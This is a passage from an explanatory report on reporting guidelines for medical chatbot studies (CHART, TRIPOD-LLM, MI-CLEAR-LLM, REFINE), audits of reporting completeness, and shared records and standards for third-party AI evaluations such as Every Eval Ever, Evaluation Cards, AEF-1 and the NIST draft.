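*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If α is 1, the formula has the same form as the Rasch model, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions.

On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 from March 2023 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark where α is 1 and GPT-4 scores 50%, the formula predicts 74% for GPT-5. The two models can be compared without a shared benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks each was tested on. GPT-4's old scores are still useful because they help establish the difficulty of the early benchmarks, to which later ones are linked.

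Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe a model. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Some scores came from outside sources that tested models in different ways. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks was also uncertain, because few models had done well on them yet. Health studies would also differ in who graded the answers, a problem that answer keys avoid.

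Pooling can also be faster than the dental example suggests. Ramadanov and colleagues searched for studies until 10 February 2026 and published about two months later. Dashti and colleagues call for "living" reviews, which researchers update as new studies appear. If each study reports which chatbot version it tested, reuses some questions from earlier studies and publishes the answers, a new result can extend the existing series soon after the chatbot's release. The result will still help to calibrate later tests after the chatbot is gone.

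## What CHART, TRIPOD-LLM and similar guidelines require, and whether reporting has improved

Analysts who pool chatbot studies can account only for details the original researchers reported. Since 2024, several groups have published reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a paper must state, to improve these records. CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, fits this field most closely because it covers only studies that test chatbots on medical evidence or health advice. Others, such as TRIPOD-LLM, cover a wider range of medical research with language models. The evidence so far shows no clear improvement in reporting, but it comes from papers published too early to be a fair test of the guidelines.

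### How CHART came about

The CHART Collaborative, an international group that includes clinicians, AI researchers, journal editors and patients, announced its plans in December 2023. It drew 120 candidate items from the gaps that Huo and colleagues had found in 137 early studies.

*Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* explains that the group then invited 1,043 people to a Delphi survey, in which participants vote, see the results and comments, and vote again. Of these, 531 completed both rounds. A panel of 48, including four patients, discussed the results in three four-hour online meetings and agreed on 12 items with 39 subitems. Researchers who had published similar studies then tested drafts on existing papers, and their feedback led to only minor changes in wording, order and layout. Six journals published the guideline in August 2025.

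This process is good evidence that the people who run, edit and use such studies agree on what a paper should contain, but it does not show that following the checklist makes a study easier to reproduce.

### What authors state under CHART

The checklist follows the order of a paper, from title to data availability. Most subitems that affect comparability concern the methods. The collaborative gives its reasons for each subitem in a companion article, *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025).

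CHART requires authors to report the name and version identifier of both the model and the chatbot, with the date of release or last update. The companion article gives "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" as an example. Authors who test a closed product must report what they can find out and list the missing information as a limitation. A paper can therefore comply with CHART even if nobody can tell which version answered the questions.

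Authors also supply all their prompts and describe where the prompts came from, who wrote them, and how they changed during development. This history matters because researchers sometimes rephrase a question until the chatbot commits to an answer. Patients may be less persistent, so the final wording could score higher than their own first attempts would.

Several subitems on questioning the chatbot require authors to report the route of access, such as the website or the API, the exact date, the city and country, and whether each prompt started a new session. Location matters because companies do not offer every model everywhere and medical recommendations differ between countries. Separate sessions prevent earlier questions from influencing later answers. The companion article counts API access as chatbot use, so readers need to know the route of access to tell whether a "chatbot" study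 tested the product that patients use.

CHART also requires authors to share all of the chatbot's answers, which another team would need in order to regrade them. Under CHART, authors who can't share the answers should report this as a major limitation.

Authors must define the reference standard used for grading, describe the graders and state whether the graders knew which chatbot had written each answer. In the companion article, evidence-based clinical guidelines are the most important source for a reference standard, but the investigators' own judgement is also acceptable. Many early studies that relied on opinion would have met the reference-standard requirement if they had reported doing so.

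Authors must also explain how they chose the sample size. The companion article recommends a statistical calculation where possible, but a team could also comply by saying that it used as many questions as its specialists had time to grade.

A shorter checklist for abstracts has 16 subitems, including the version, the route of access and the query date. If Studies A and B, the invented pair from the first section, had followed it, their abstracts would have contained much of what was missing. Fitting everything in would be hard, though, because a 250-word abstract leaves about 16 words for each subitem.

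### A completed checklist can still be wrong

To show how authors might fill in the checklist, the collaborative invented a study in which a team asks ChatGPT-4o about 60 cases of appendicitis. The team uses the website on 25 April 2025 and reports the version as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and the temperature as 0.8.

A real team using the website could not have known the version or set the temperature. Park, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*, note that a website labelled "gpt-4o" could be running any of at least three snapshots without notice. The invented date is also the day OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update described earlier, so a real team might have received answers from two versions.

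The example also contradicts itself. The team reports that two surgeons thought one of the chatbot's wrong answers could have caused considerable harm, but then reports detecting no potentially harmful answers.

The collaborative warns that these entries illustrate the format and are not models of good method. Still, they show that an editor learns little from checking that every row is filled in. Someone has to compare the entries with each other and with what a user of that product could know.

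### TRIPOD-LLM, MI-CLEAR-LLM and REFINE

TRIPOD-LLM covers all kinds of medical research with language models, from summarising records to predicting outcomes. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, adapted it from TRIPOD, a 2015 guideline for studies that predict a patient's diagnosis or prognosis. TRIPOD-LLM has 19 items and 50 subitems. 32 of the subitems apply to every study, and the rest depend on the research design and the task.

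Under TRIPOD-LLM, a team that tested ChatGPT's answers to patients' written questions would choose the design "LLM evaluation" and the task "long-form question-answering". It would report the settings used to generate the answers, such as temperature, and measures of the answers' quality. It could skip the items on how developers built the model. It could also skip the items on a study protocol and registration, which apply only to evaluations in healthcare settings, whereas CHART requires a protocol.

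Gallifant and colleagues' TRIPOD-LLM lists "conversational agent (chatbot)" as a separate task, but no item in its checklist applies specifically to that task. A team could therefore complete the checklist without stating whether it sent the chatbot single questions or held conversations with it.

MI-CLEAR-LLM is narrower. Park (2024) introduced the original version in an editorial, and the 2025 update has eight categories. They cover how researchers chose, accessed and prompted the model, how they handled randomness in its responses, and whether it might have been exposed to the test questions before. MI-CLEAR-LLM has no items on the reference standard or the graders, and Park and colleagues intend it to complement broader guidelines.

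The strength of MI-CLEAR-LLM is its detail on reporting repeated answers. Under the guideline, authors state how many times they asked each question, how they combined the answers and how consistent the answers were. The method of combining them can change a score substantially. Suppose a chatbot has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, and researchers ask each one three times. If the attempts are independent, the chatbot's expected score is 97% when one right answer out of three is enough, 78% by majority vote and 34% when all three must be right.

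Park and colleagues also recommend publishing prompts as text that readers can copy and paste. They cite a radiology study in which changing "calculate" to "determine" in a prompt asking for a liver-lesion category substantially changed the output. For standalone questions, they generally prefer the API to the website because each request is independent and researchers control more of the settings. The API suits tests of a model's knowledge but not studies of the advice patients receive.

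REFINE, from February 2026, is the most recent of the four. Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues developed its 44 items with 54 panellists (*Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*, 2026). About two thirds of the development group specialised in AI for radiology. The items range from generation settings to safety monitoring in clinics. All 39 items in the first draft passed the first vote, and the panel then approved additions. The developers did not test the checklist with outside users before releasing it.

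The table compares the four guidelines on the six inputs to a score.

| Input | CHART | TRIPOD-LLM | MI-CLEAR-LLM (2025) | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Name and version of model and chatbot; query date | Name, version and last training date; query date for closed models | Name, version and developer; query date for closed models | Name, version and release date; access date if there is no release date |
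| Surrounding product | Route of access; place | No separate item | Route of access and reason for it; system prompt and memory if known | Route of access; memory; external tools |
| Items | Sources; how authors chose the sample size | Sources, dates and description of the test data | Type and source of data; overlap with training data | Origin, content and earlier use of the dataset |
| Prompting procedure | Full prompts and their development; separate sessions or not | How authors designed and selected prompts | Exact text of representative prompts; order and grouping of queries | Full prompts with version history; single questions or conversation |
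| Chance | Any check of reproducibility | Temperature and similar settings; consistency of outputs | Settings; number of attempts; how authors combined them | Settings; number of attempts; how authors selected outputs |
| Grading | Reference standard; graders; blinding; measures | Graders' qualifications, instructions and agreement | No item | Reference standard; graders; reliability; measures |

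Each guideline has gaps that could prevent comparison between studies. CHART has no separate entry for temperature, and its companion article discusses temperature only for models that researchers have modified. The TRIPOD-LLM checklist does not explicitly require the full prompts or a statement about blinding. REFINE's item on model identity calls for the date of access only when no official release date is available. A study of the ChatGPT website could satisfy that item by giving GPT-5's release date, although OpenAI repeatedly changed the model afterward.

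### The limits of a complete report

CHART's subitem on statistical methods includes "any evaluation of reproducibility", but according to the companion article, this applies only if researchers carried one out. In the invented appendicitis study, the team completes the entry by stating that it did not assess reproducibility. CHART doesn't require researchers to repeat questions, reuse questions from earlier studies or grade answers on a common scale.

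The collaborative also declines to recommend particular performance measures, because the field is changing quickly, and does not endorse a single system for classifying harm. This makes sense for a reporting guideline, which has to fit studies of acne as well as studies of strokes. A compulsory scale could also lock researchers into a poor choice. But without shared measures, two papers can comply fully and still measure different things. For example, the nerve-pain and vitamin D studies from 2026 both drew on CHART, but their rates of unsafe answers were based on different definitions.

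Better reporting would let readers see such differences. It would also let analysts group studies by version, which would make meta-analyses more informative even if researchers changed nothing else about their studies.

CHART does not cover randomised trials or studies that follow patients over time, so it would not apply on its own to research like the trial in which 1,298 people used chatbots. The collaborative recommends using CHART alongside an established guideline, such as CONSORT for randomised trials, until it publishes extensions for these designs.

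*Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* checked reports of such trials against 14 items from CONSORT-AI, a version of CONSORT for trials of AI. Nearly all (98.6%) fully reported the system's intended use, but only 41.9% fully reported data sharing and 36.5% the analysis of errors. None described how the researchers handled poor-quality input data.

CHART also doesn't assess the quality of a study. A team could test one chatbot on ten questions, collect one answer to each, grade the answers without blinding and report all of this perfectly, but the evidence would still be weak. *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* notes that no quality-appraisal tool exists for these studies, so reviewers sometimes make their own. *Performance of large language models in the Chinese National Medical Licensing Examinations*, a 2026 review, used a 12-item checklist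 adapted from two earlier studies but did not formally validate it. When reviews use different checklists, a study rated "high-quality" in one may not be rated that way in another.

The CHART collaborative intends to keep the guideline up to date. Its steering group meets every six months, and any change to an item needs the support of 90% of a standing 14-member panel. By the end of 2026, the group is due to review how often it monitors and updates the guideline, but this review does not commit it to a new version.

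No update to CHART appears to have come out by early December 2026. The EQUATOR Network's library of reporting guidelines lists only the original papers in its entry for *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, but this is weak evidence because EQUATOR last revised the entry on 6 August 2025.

### Reporting before and after July 2024

The most direct evidence on whether guidelines have changed reporting comes from radiology. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 246 studies published between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the end of 2024, and divided them at 25 July 2024, when the first version of TRIPOD-LLM appeared online.

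| Detail in the paper | Before 25 July 2024 (124 studies) | From 25 July 2024 (122 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | 26.6% | 28.7% |
| Date of use | 37.1% | 34.4% |
| Whether researchers used an API | 26.6% | 23.8% |
| Full prompts | 51.6% | 30.3% |
| Number of attempts | 27.4% | 18.0% |
| Temperature or a similar setting | 13.7% | 19.4% |

After correcting for multiple comparisons, Suh and colleagues found only one significant change in these details, a fall in the share of papers with full prompts. The small rise for exact versions could easily be due to chance. Its 95% interval runs from about −9 to +13 percentage points, which is compatible with a modest improvement or a modest decline.

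This is a weak test of the guidelines, mainly because the later period lasted only five months and the researchers sorted papers by publication date. A team whose paper came out in October 2024 had probably run its tests and submitted its manuscript before TRIPOD-LLM appeared. The radiology exam study described earlier, for example, came out 13 months after its tests. Authors who read a new checklist after finishing their tests can add a prompt they saved, but they can't recover a query date or version that nobody recorded.

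The other guidelines had even less chance to influence these papers. MI-CLEAR-LLM appeared in September 2024, the journal version of TRIPOD-LLM in January 2025 and CHART in August 2025. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that too little time had passed to measure the guidelines' effect.

As the share of papers with full prompts fell, the share with only some of the prompts, or examples of them, rose from 25.8% to 40.2%. The share with any prompts, complete or partial, fell from 77% to 70%, which could be due to chance. Authors therefore seem to have replaced full prompts with examples more often than they left prompts out altogether.

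Greater use of hospital data may have contributed. The share of studies using it rose from 37.9% to 45.1%, and prompts that contain patients' records are harder to publish. July 2024 is also a poor dividing line for the reporting of prompts, because the published TRIPOD-LLM checklist does not explicitly require full prompts.

Most of these studies also tested tasks such as interpreting radiology cases or working with radiology reports. Only about 15% tested answers to radiology questions or recommendations, which is closer to chatbot health advice.

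### Audits that disagree about the same detail

Other reviews show how complete reporting was before the guidelines. One applied the original MI-CLEAR-LLM checklist to 159 studies published by June 2024 in clinical journals ranked in the top tenth of their field. The typical study met six of the 14 requirements and none met more than 11, so reporting was incomplete even in leading journals. About half gave the query date (50.9%) and the exact wording of the prompts (49.1%), and 15.1% clearly documented how they handled random variation in the model's output.

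These researchers found that 96.9% of studies reported the model's version, compared with 27.6% in the radiology review by Suh and colleagues. Differences between journals may explain part of the gap, but most of it probably comes from how each team defined "version". Suh and colleagues counted only an exact version, while the other team probably accepted a name such as "GPT-4". Huo and colleagues looked for a full description and found it in only one of 137 studies.

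The results of reporting reviews, like those of chatbot tests, therefore depend on the grading rule. If an audit next year found that 60% of papers reported the version, readers would need to know what the auditors had accepted as a version to tell whether reporting had improved. For query dates, which leave less room for interpretation, the two reviews' figures are much closer (50.9% and 35.8%).

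*Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* (Unger, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) adds a smaller baseline by checking 23 studies against TRIPOD-LLM. Most described their background and aims adequately, but many left out details of the data, the model and the prompts, and few shared code. The review came out in September 2025, but its literature search dates from 21 July 2024, four days before TRIPOD-LLM appeared, so none of the 23 papers could have followed the published guideline.

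Nobody appears to have published an audit of how well papers follow CHART. One is now feasible, because researchers who planned their studies after August 2025 have begun to publish them. An auditor would ideally sort papers by when the research began and compare those that used the checklist with those that did not. Detecting a rise from 27% to 40% in the share of papers that report a given detail would take about 200 papers in each group, by the formula from the section on chance.

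Even that comparison would not prove that CHART caused the difference, because careful teams are more likely to use a checklist. A fairer test would compare reporting in the same journals before and after they started requiring CHART, with journals that did not require it as a control.

How researchers use CHART probably matters too. Li and colleagues followed its recommendations by recording model identifiers, access routes, dates and prompting strategies during their study. *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information*, another 2026 study, tested four chatbots on 15 queries about tight foreskins and aligned its report with CHART "where the available study records permitted". Counting citations of CHART would treat the two papers alike, although only Li and colleagues clearly used the guideline to decide what to record.

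### How well authors follow older guidelines

The CHART Collaborative expects reporting to improve because it improved after earlier guidelines were published. Experience with those guidelines suggests that reporting can improve and still be far from complete. CONSORT dates from 1996, but according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, adherence in leading medical journals still ranges from 55% to 78%, with an overall rate of about 67%.

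Guidelines for prediction models have had similar results. *Machine Learning–Based Prognostic Models for Functional Outcomes in Spinal Cord Injury* found a median adherence to TRIPOD of 74.2% across 19 studies. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, a review of cancer care, found an average adherence to the newer TRIPOD+AI of 60% across 28 studies. The two reviews used different checklists and covered different subjects, so the lower figure does not mean reporting got worse.

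These averages also don't show which details are missing. In the review of cancer care, all 28 studies reported their background and objectives, but only seven (25%) reported how they handled imbalanced data and only four (14%) reported on model updating. The kidney review and the review of randomised trials found the same pattern. Authors usually write an introduction and state their aims with or without a checklist, so these items raise the average without making a study easier to repeat.

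A high CHART score could be equally misleading. A paper that reported 36 of the 39 subitems would score 92%, but if the missing three were the chatbot's version, the prompts and the chatbot's answers, no later team could repeat the test or regrade the results. Anyone auditing chatbot studies should therefore report separately whether papers included each of these details.

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) reports that many journals now require a checklist. But it is easier to make researchers submit a checklist than to make them supply the information it covers. *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, a completed checklist from a published study, lists the study protocol as "N/A". Any study can have a protocol, so readers can tell that none is available but not whether the team planned its analysis in advance.

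The CONSORT figures suggest that endorsement by leading journals is not enough to ensure complete reporting, but they don't show how much it improves when an editor checks every entry and returns papers with gaps. In a chatbot study, an editor can check within minutes whether the supplement contains every prompt and answer. Checking the chatbot version takes more knowledge, as the invented appendicitis study shows.

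### The cost of overlapping checklists

Researchers can now choose from many checklists, including the four compared above. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* also mentions FLAIR for radiology, and Mese and colleagues describe DEAL, which has separate paths for teams that develop models and teams that use existing ones. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* adds a 24-item list for studies of medical summaries. Its developers had found that 211 of 216 such studies cited no reporting standard.

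A team that tests a chatbot on questions about X-rays could reasonably use CHART, TRIPOD-LLM and REFINE, which have 133 entries between them, counting subitems. Many entries concern the same facts and others do not apply to the study, but the team still has to go through them all. *EvidenceAgentBench*, a test of AI agents that search the medical literature, includes completed TRIPOD-LLM and CHART checklists in an appendix and explains why certain rows did not apply. Such checklists help readers find particular details, but filling them in takes time that a small clinical team might prefer to spend repeating its questions to the chatbot.

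The terminology is also inconsistent. If a chatbot looks up passages from a clinical guideline before it answers, the CHART glossary calls it a "tuned" model, while the companion article's explanation of the checklist mentions the same technique under "fine-tuned" models. REFINE calls the technique a form of "inference-time adaptation". Park and colleagues reserve "fine-tuning" for changes to the model's weights, which this technique doesn't alter. An analyst who grouped papers by these labels could separate studies that did the same thing, or combine one that changed the weights with one that did not.

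A choice of checklists also lets authors avoid disclosing weaknesses in their studies. A team whose graders knew which chatbot they were marking has to disclose this under CHART but could complete TRIPOD-LLM without mentioning it. Most teams probably use the checklist their journal or colleagues recommend, but a completed checklist may still leave out something important.

There are reasons to have more than one guideline. A study of summaries needs details about the original documents that would be irrelevant to a test of how a chatbot answers patients' questions. MI-CLEAR-LLM is short enough to use while planning a study, and it covers repeated answers more thoroughly than CHART does. All four guidelines include the model's name and version and some account of the prompts, so a team that records these carefully can reuse them whichever guideline it follows.

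Researchers would duplicate less work if they could enter each fact once and use it for several guidelines. REFINE's website exports a completed checklist as a spreadsheet for use in systematic reviews, which is a small step towards machine-readable records. A reviewer could merge the spreadsheets from 50 studies in minutes, but only if all 50 teams had used REFINE.

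## Standards for third-party evaluations of AI systems in general

People who test AI systems on mathematics, programming or general knowledge leave out many of the same details as health researchers. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public database of AI test results from papers, leaderboards (public rankings of models) and testing software logs. By 4 May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, which had come in 31 different formats.

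Every result included the model's name, but most lacked the settings used to produce the score. On average across the 31 formats, only 23% of results included the temperature and 27% included the serving platform (the company or service that ran the model). Weighting every format equally overstates how often the platform is reported, because the largest sources rarely include it. About 98% of all results lack it.

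The database also names models inconsistently. Its list of the most frequently tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 results, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604. The total of 22,235 models therefore counts some more than once.

Details that evaluators leave out of their reports can have large effects on scores. Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge, when tested with a program called HELM, and 48.8 with another called lm-eval-harness. The gap is almost the same as the 15 points between the invented Studies A and B, although here both scores came from the same model and were graded with an answer key instead of by people.

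### Rerunning published tests

Batzner and colleagues also tried to reproduce some published results. They reran fourteen benchmarks on three older open-weight models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) and compared the scores with HELM's official records question by question. The mismatches across these 42 comparisons had several unrelated causes.

Three comparisons failed completely, all on a benchmark in which the model decides whether two shop listings describe the same product. The official and new files each contained 1,000 questions with the same identification numbers, but no question appeared in both. A change in pandas, a common data-handling library, had altered the order of the product list, so the testing software sampled different products even though it used the same random seed.

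The researchers caught this because they matched questions by a hash, a short code computed from the text of each question and its reference answer. If they had matched by number, they would have compared scores on unrelated questions without noticing.

In the official run, Pythia scored zero on a reasoning benchmark because HELM cut off each answer at the first line break, and every answer began with one, which left them all blank. The rerun produced non-blank answers, some of them correct. The official run had probably gone through a hosting company, while the rerun used local software. The official zero therefore resulted from how the software handled line breaks and doesn't measure how well Pythia could reason.

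On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched for each model. The test used a temperature of 1, so some scores would have changed by chance. If a model has a probability *p* of getting a question right, two independent runs agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If *p* were 4% for every question, the runs would agree 92% of the time. The official files also kept one answer per question, while the rerun files kept five.

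Smaller differences remained, mostly for Pythia, and the researchers could not establish their cause. Yet conditions were much better than in a test of a commercial chatbot's website, because the weights were public, the prompts were available and software did the grading.

### What a shared record contains

*Every Eval Ever* also defines a standard record for a single test run, in a format that software can read and check. The record has five blocks, and the table shows how someone could fill them in for the study in which Caf and colleagues asked ChatGPT about acne.

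| Block | What it contains | Entry for the acne study |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, their relationship to the developer, and whether the result comes from a document or directly from a run | Caf and colleagues; third party; published article |
| Model | Developer, model name, and the platform or local software that ran it | OpenAI; "ChatGPT-5", exact version unknown; ChatGPT website |
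| Settings | Temperature, maximum answer length and similar settings | Temperature unknown; each question asked in a new session |
| Results | Score, what it measures, its range, whether higher is better, and its uncertainty | 0.653; share of answers marked "appropriate" by a majority of three dermatologists; 0 to 1; higher is better; 75 answers to 25 questions |
| Item-level data (optional) | Each prompt, answer and score | 75 entries, each with a question in Turkish, ChatGPT's answer and the majority's mark |

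The results block prevents a common confusion between measures that share a name. Perplexity, for example, measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word on the same standard text. The predictions are identical in both cases, but someone who saw only "perplexity" might think the model had got worse. "Accuracy" in health studies needs the same care.

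The record suits tests of models better than tests of deployed chatbots, so the acne study fits it imperfectly. The platform field is for API services, so the website would have to go under "additional details", along with memory and web search. For models from outside Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the project's instructions call for the exact API name, which the ChatGPT website does not display. Entering "gpt-5-2025-08-07", one of the examples in the instructions, would be a guess, and ChatGPT's router could have sent different acne questions to different models.

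The only date a record must include is the date it was created. The test date is optional, although for a website it is often the best clue to the version tested. A volunteer could enter the acne study in 2026 and leave out the test date of August 2025, and the record would still pass the automatic check.

Item-level entries also have one score per answer. The volunteer could preserve the three dermatologists' separate marks only by putting them in an optional field for extra information. Without those marks, nobody could recalculate how often the dermatologists agreed.

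### Partial records and conflicting results

Batzner and colleagues require few fields because a stricter rule would exclude most existing results. Requiring the temperature, for example, would have excluded nearly all the results from papers and leaderboards. An incomplete record can still be useful because it shows that someone ran the test, where to find the source and which details are missing. Another team might be able to supply those details.

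A large database may therefore contain few comparable results. An analyst studying the effect of the serving platform can use only the roughly 2% of rows that report it, and the evaluators who reported it may not be typical. The automatic check also confirms only that an entry has the right form, so it cannot detect a wrong temperature or a guessed version.

The project also keeps results that contradict each other. Every run gets its own random identifier, and the maintainers do not decide which of two valid results is correct. Both scores for LLaMA 65B can therefore stay in the database, each with the name of the software that produced it. If the maintainers had kept only the higher score, or the average of 56, readers could not have discovered that the software affected the score.

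Accepted records never change. If contributors find an error, they add a new record that points to the old one, and a retracted record stays in place with a label. This lets other researchers repeat an old analysis with the same data, including any errors.

However, analysts have to find duplicates themselves. The same result might enter the database from a paper, a leaderboard and the original team's files. If an analyst treated three copies of Study A's 40 answers as 120 independent answers, the standard error would fall from 5.6 percentage points to 3.3 without any new evidence. The software warns about likely duplicates at submission, but it can miss copies if the model or metric has a different name.

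### Evaluation cards and item-level databases

Three other projects address different parts of the problem. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines existing databases and adds warnings about missing information. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate project despite the similar name, proposes that developers publish a short summary with each model. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing every answer and score, and introduces the OpenEval database.

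| | What it adds | Who fills it in | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | A standard record of each test run | Evaluators and volunteers, with conversion software | More than 200,000 results by May 2026 |
| Evaluation Cards | Warnings about missing settings, thin documentation, the source of a score and conflicting scores | Mostly software, using Every Eval Ever and other databases | A public website covering 5,816 models |
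| EvalCards | A summary of the languages, abilities and risks that evaluators tested | The model's developer | Three examples, all by the researchers |
| OpenEval | Answers and scores for individual questions | The project team and other contributors, with conversion software | 10.7 million responses from 444 models |

A database can grow because its creators collect more, even if developers and evaluators haven't changed their habits. At least one study by other researchers, on benchmarks that have become too easy, drew on *Every Eval Ever*. Reuel and colleagues are also working on integration with Hugging Face, which would show their warnings to people choosing models.

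Filling in cards automatically avoids the work that has held back earlier documentation schemes, but it depends on what others have published. Reuel and colleagues examined about 50,000 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. The summary for non-specialists states such gaps plainly, for example "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

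They also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Of 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, 94 (51.9%) had scores that differed by more than 5%. The 5% threshold ignores sample size, which makes it unsuitable for small health studies. If a chatbot's true score were 85%, its scores on two random sets of 40 questions would differ by more than five points over 40% of the time.

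Reuel and colleagues' software also has to recognise different names for the same model, and they give "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" as an example. But "gpt-4" might refer to the March or the June 2023 version, and the two behaved very differently in Chen and colleagues' tests. Merging these names would hide a change that an analyst might want to study.

*EvalCards* covers information that score tables usually leave out. Dhar and colleagues filled in cards for three models from public documents. For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they found scores on 13 benchmarks but could not determine the metric for any of them. The documentation for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base described training in 119 languages but did not clearly identify which ones the developer had tested. For Ai2's OLMo 2, they found only an average safety score over six datasets, which could hide a poor result on one of them.

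Such a card would help a Turkish clinic see whether anyone had tested a chatbot in Turkish, but it would not show how the chatbot answered a particular question. Dhar and colleagues have not yet tested whether readers find the cards useful, and they say such tests are needed.

Item-level data can reveal flaws in a test. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* describes an analysis of 1,000 deduction puzzles about which animals fear which others. The puzzles fell into three groups according to which models got them right, and the groups closely matched the puzzles' correct answers. For instance, nearly all the puzzles with the answer "wolf" were in one group. The scores therefore seem to depend partly on how readily a model names a particular animal. A triage test could have the same flaw if a chatbot favoured one of the four answer letters.

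The same paper compares each question with the rest of its benchmark. If models that do well overall tend to get a question wrong, the question may be ambiguous or the answer key may contain an error. The analysis used 66 models on MMLU, while a typical health comparison has five chatbots. A clinic can't do this analysis well alone, but the answers it collects would become more useful as other teams put the same questions to other models.

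### What only developers can supply

Outside evaluators can record their own prompts, dates and grading rules, but they depend on developers for several other details. Developers have reported their own evaluations poorly. Reuel and colleagues found 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outsider had published results. On average, the outsiders reported 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers reported none.

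The most useful addition would be a stable version identifier that users can see. On a website, the identifier would have to cover the whole product, because a dated model name would not have revealed the shortened thinking time in ChatGPT in January 2026. A company could number each combination of weights, system prompt, router and settings, and include the number in exported conversations. Researchers could then tell when two answers came from different set-ups, even if the company kept the details secret.

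A *change log* would help researchers find out why a result had changed. OpenAI already publishes one, but it rarely gives the size of an update's effect. Even a short note that an update affected medical answers, web search or safety referrals would help health researchers decide which questions to repeat. Companies should also log mistakes and temporary faults, with start and end times, so that researchers can exclude the affected answers.

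*Notice before retirement* lets a team compare the old version with its successor while both are available. OpenAI generally keeps an old model in ChatGPT for 90 days, which is long enough. A team could put 60 questions to both versions in the same week, save the answers and grade them later. If the company withdrew the old version without notice, the team might have only that version's answers from an earlier study, perhaps collected with different settings.

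Saved answers cover only the questions that evaluators asked at the time. If doctors discover a new drug interaction in 2027, they may want to know whether a chatbot from 2025 gave dangerous advice about it. To find out, they would need *continued research access* to the old version. Keeping every version available all the time would be expensive, because each one needs hardware and compatible software. A developer could instead reopen selected versions to researchers for a few weeks each year. The developer would also have to preserve the system prompt and search settings, because they were part of the chatbot along with the model.

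*Permission to publish* matters most when evaluators need special access, for example to a model that is not yet public. SecureBio, an organisation that tests whether AI models could help people cause biological harm, shows developers its reports before publication. Developers can identify confidential business information for removal, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also states in its report if it had too little access to judge a model properly. Without such terms, a developer could allow ten evaluations and let only the three most favourable be published, which would mislead readers even if all three were accurate.

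### Current standards and whom they bind

SecureBio's rules build on AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the forum's founding members include the research organisations METR, RAND and Transluce, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1. As SecureBio applies the standard, evaluators must obtain enough access, disclose funding and other conflicts of interest, control their own methods and conclusions, describe their settings and results, and never accept payment that depends on the outcome.

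AEF-1 binds only the organisations that adopt it. A developer can still refuse access, leaving the evaluator to either decline the work or disclose the limitation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) used the standard to assess twelve evaluation projects and found that it fitted some of them poorly, because it was designed for third-party tests of developers' systems. Health-chatbot studies are such tests, so the rules on funding and independence would suit them, but two teams could follow these rules and still use incompatible grading scales.

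STREAM is closer to CHART, since it concerns what a report contains. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) presents it as a standard for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model has dangerous chemical or biological knowledge. Its developers consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria in six categories, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which used them to score companies' reports. Companies can follow STREAM voluntarily, and outsiders can apply it to a report without the company's agreement. The first version does not cover red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, or studies of how much a model helps people do a task.

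The US standards agency NIST released a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The guide is voluntary and still appears to be a draft. Its intended readers include third-party evaluators and organisations that deploy AI, so a hospital could use it, but it does not cover tests in which doctors grade the answers.

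The draft concentrates on what models can do. Researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to give reliability more weight, because a model can be accurate on average and still fail unpredictably. A companion NIST report on the uncertainty of benchmark scores analyses results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. It uses generalised linear mixed models, which are statistical methods that can separate differences between questions from other variation. Health researchers could use the same methods on item-level data from their own studies.

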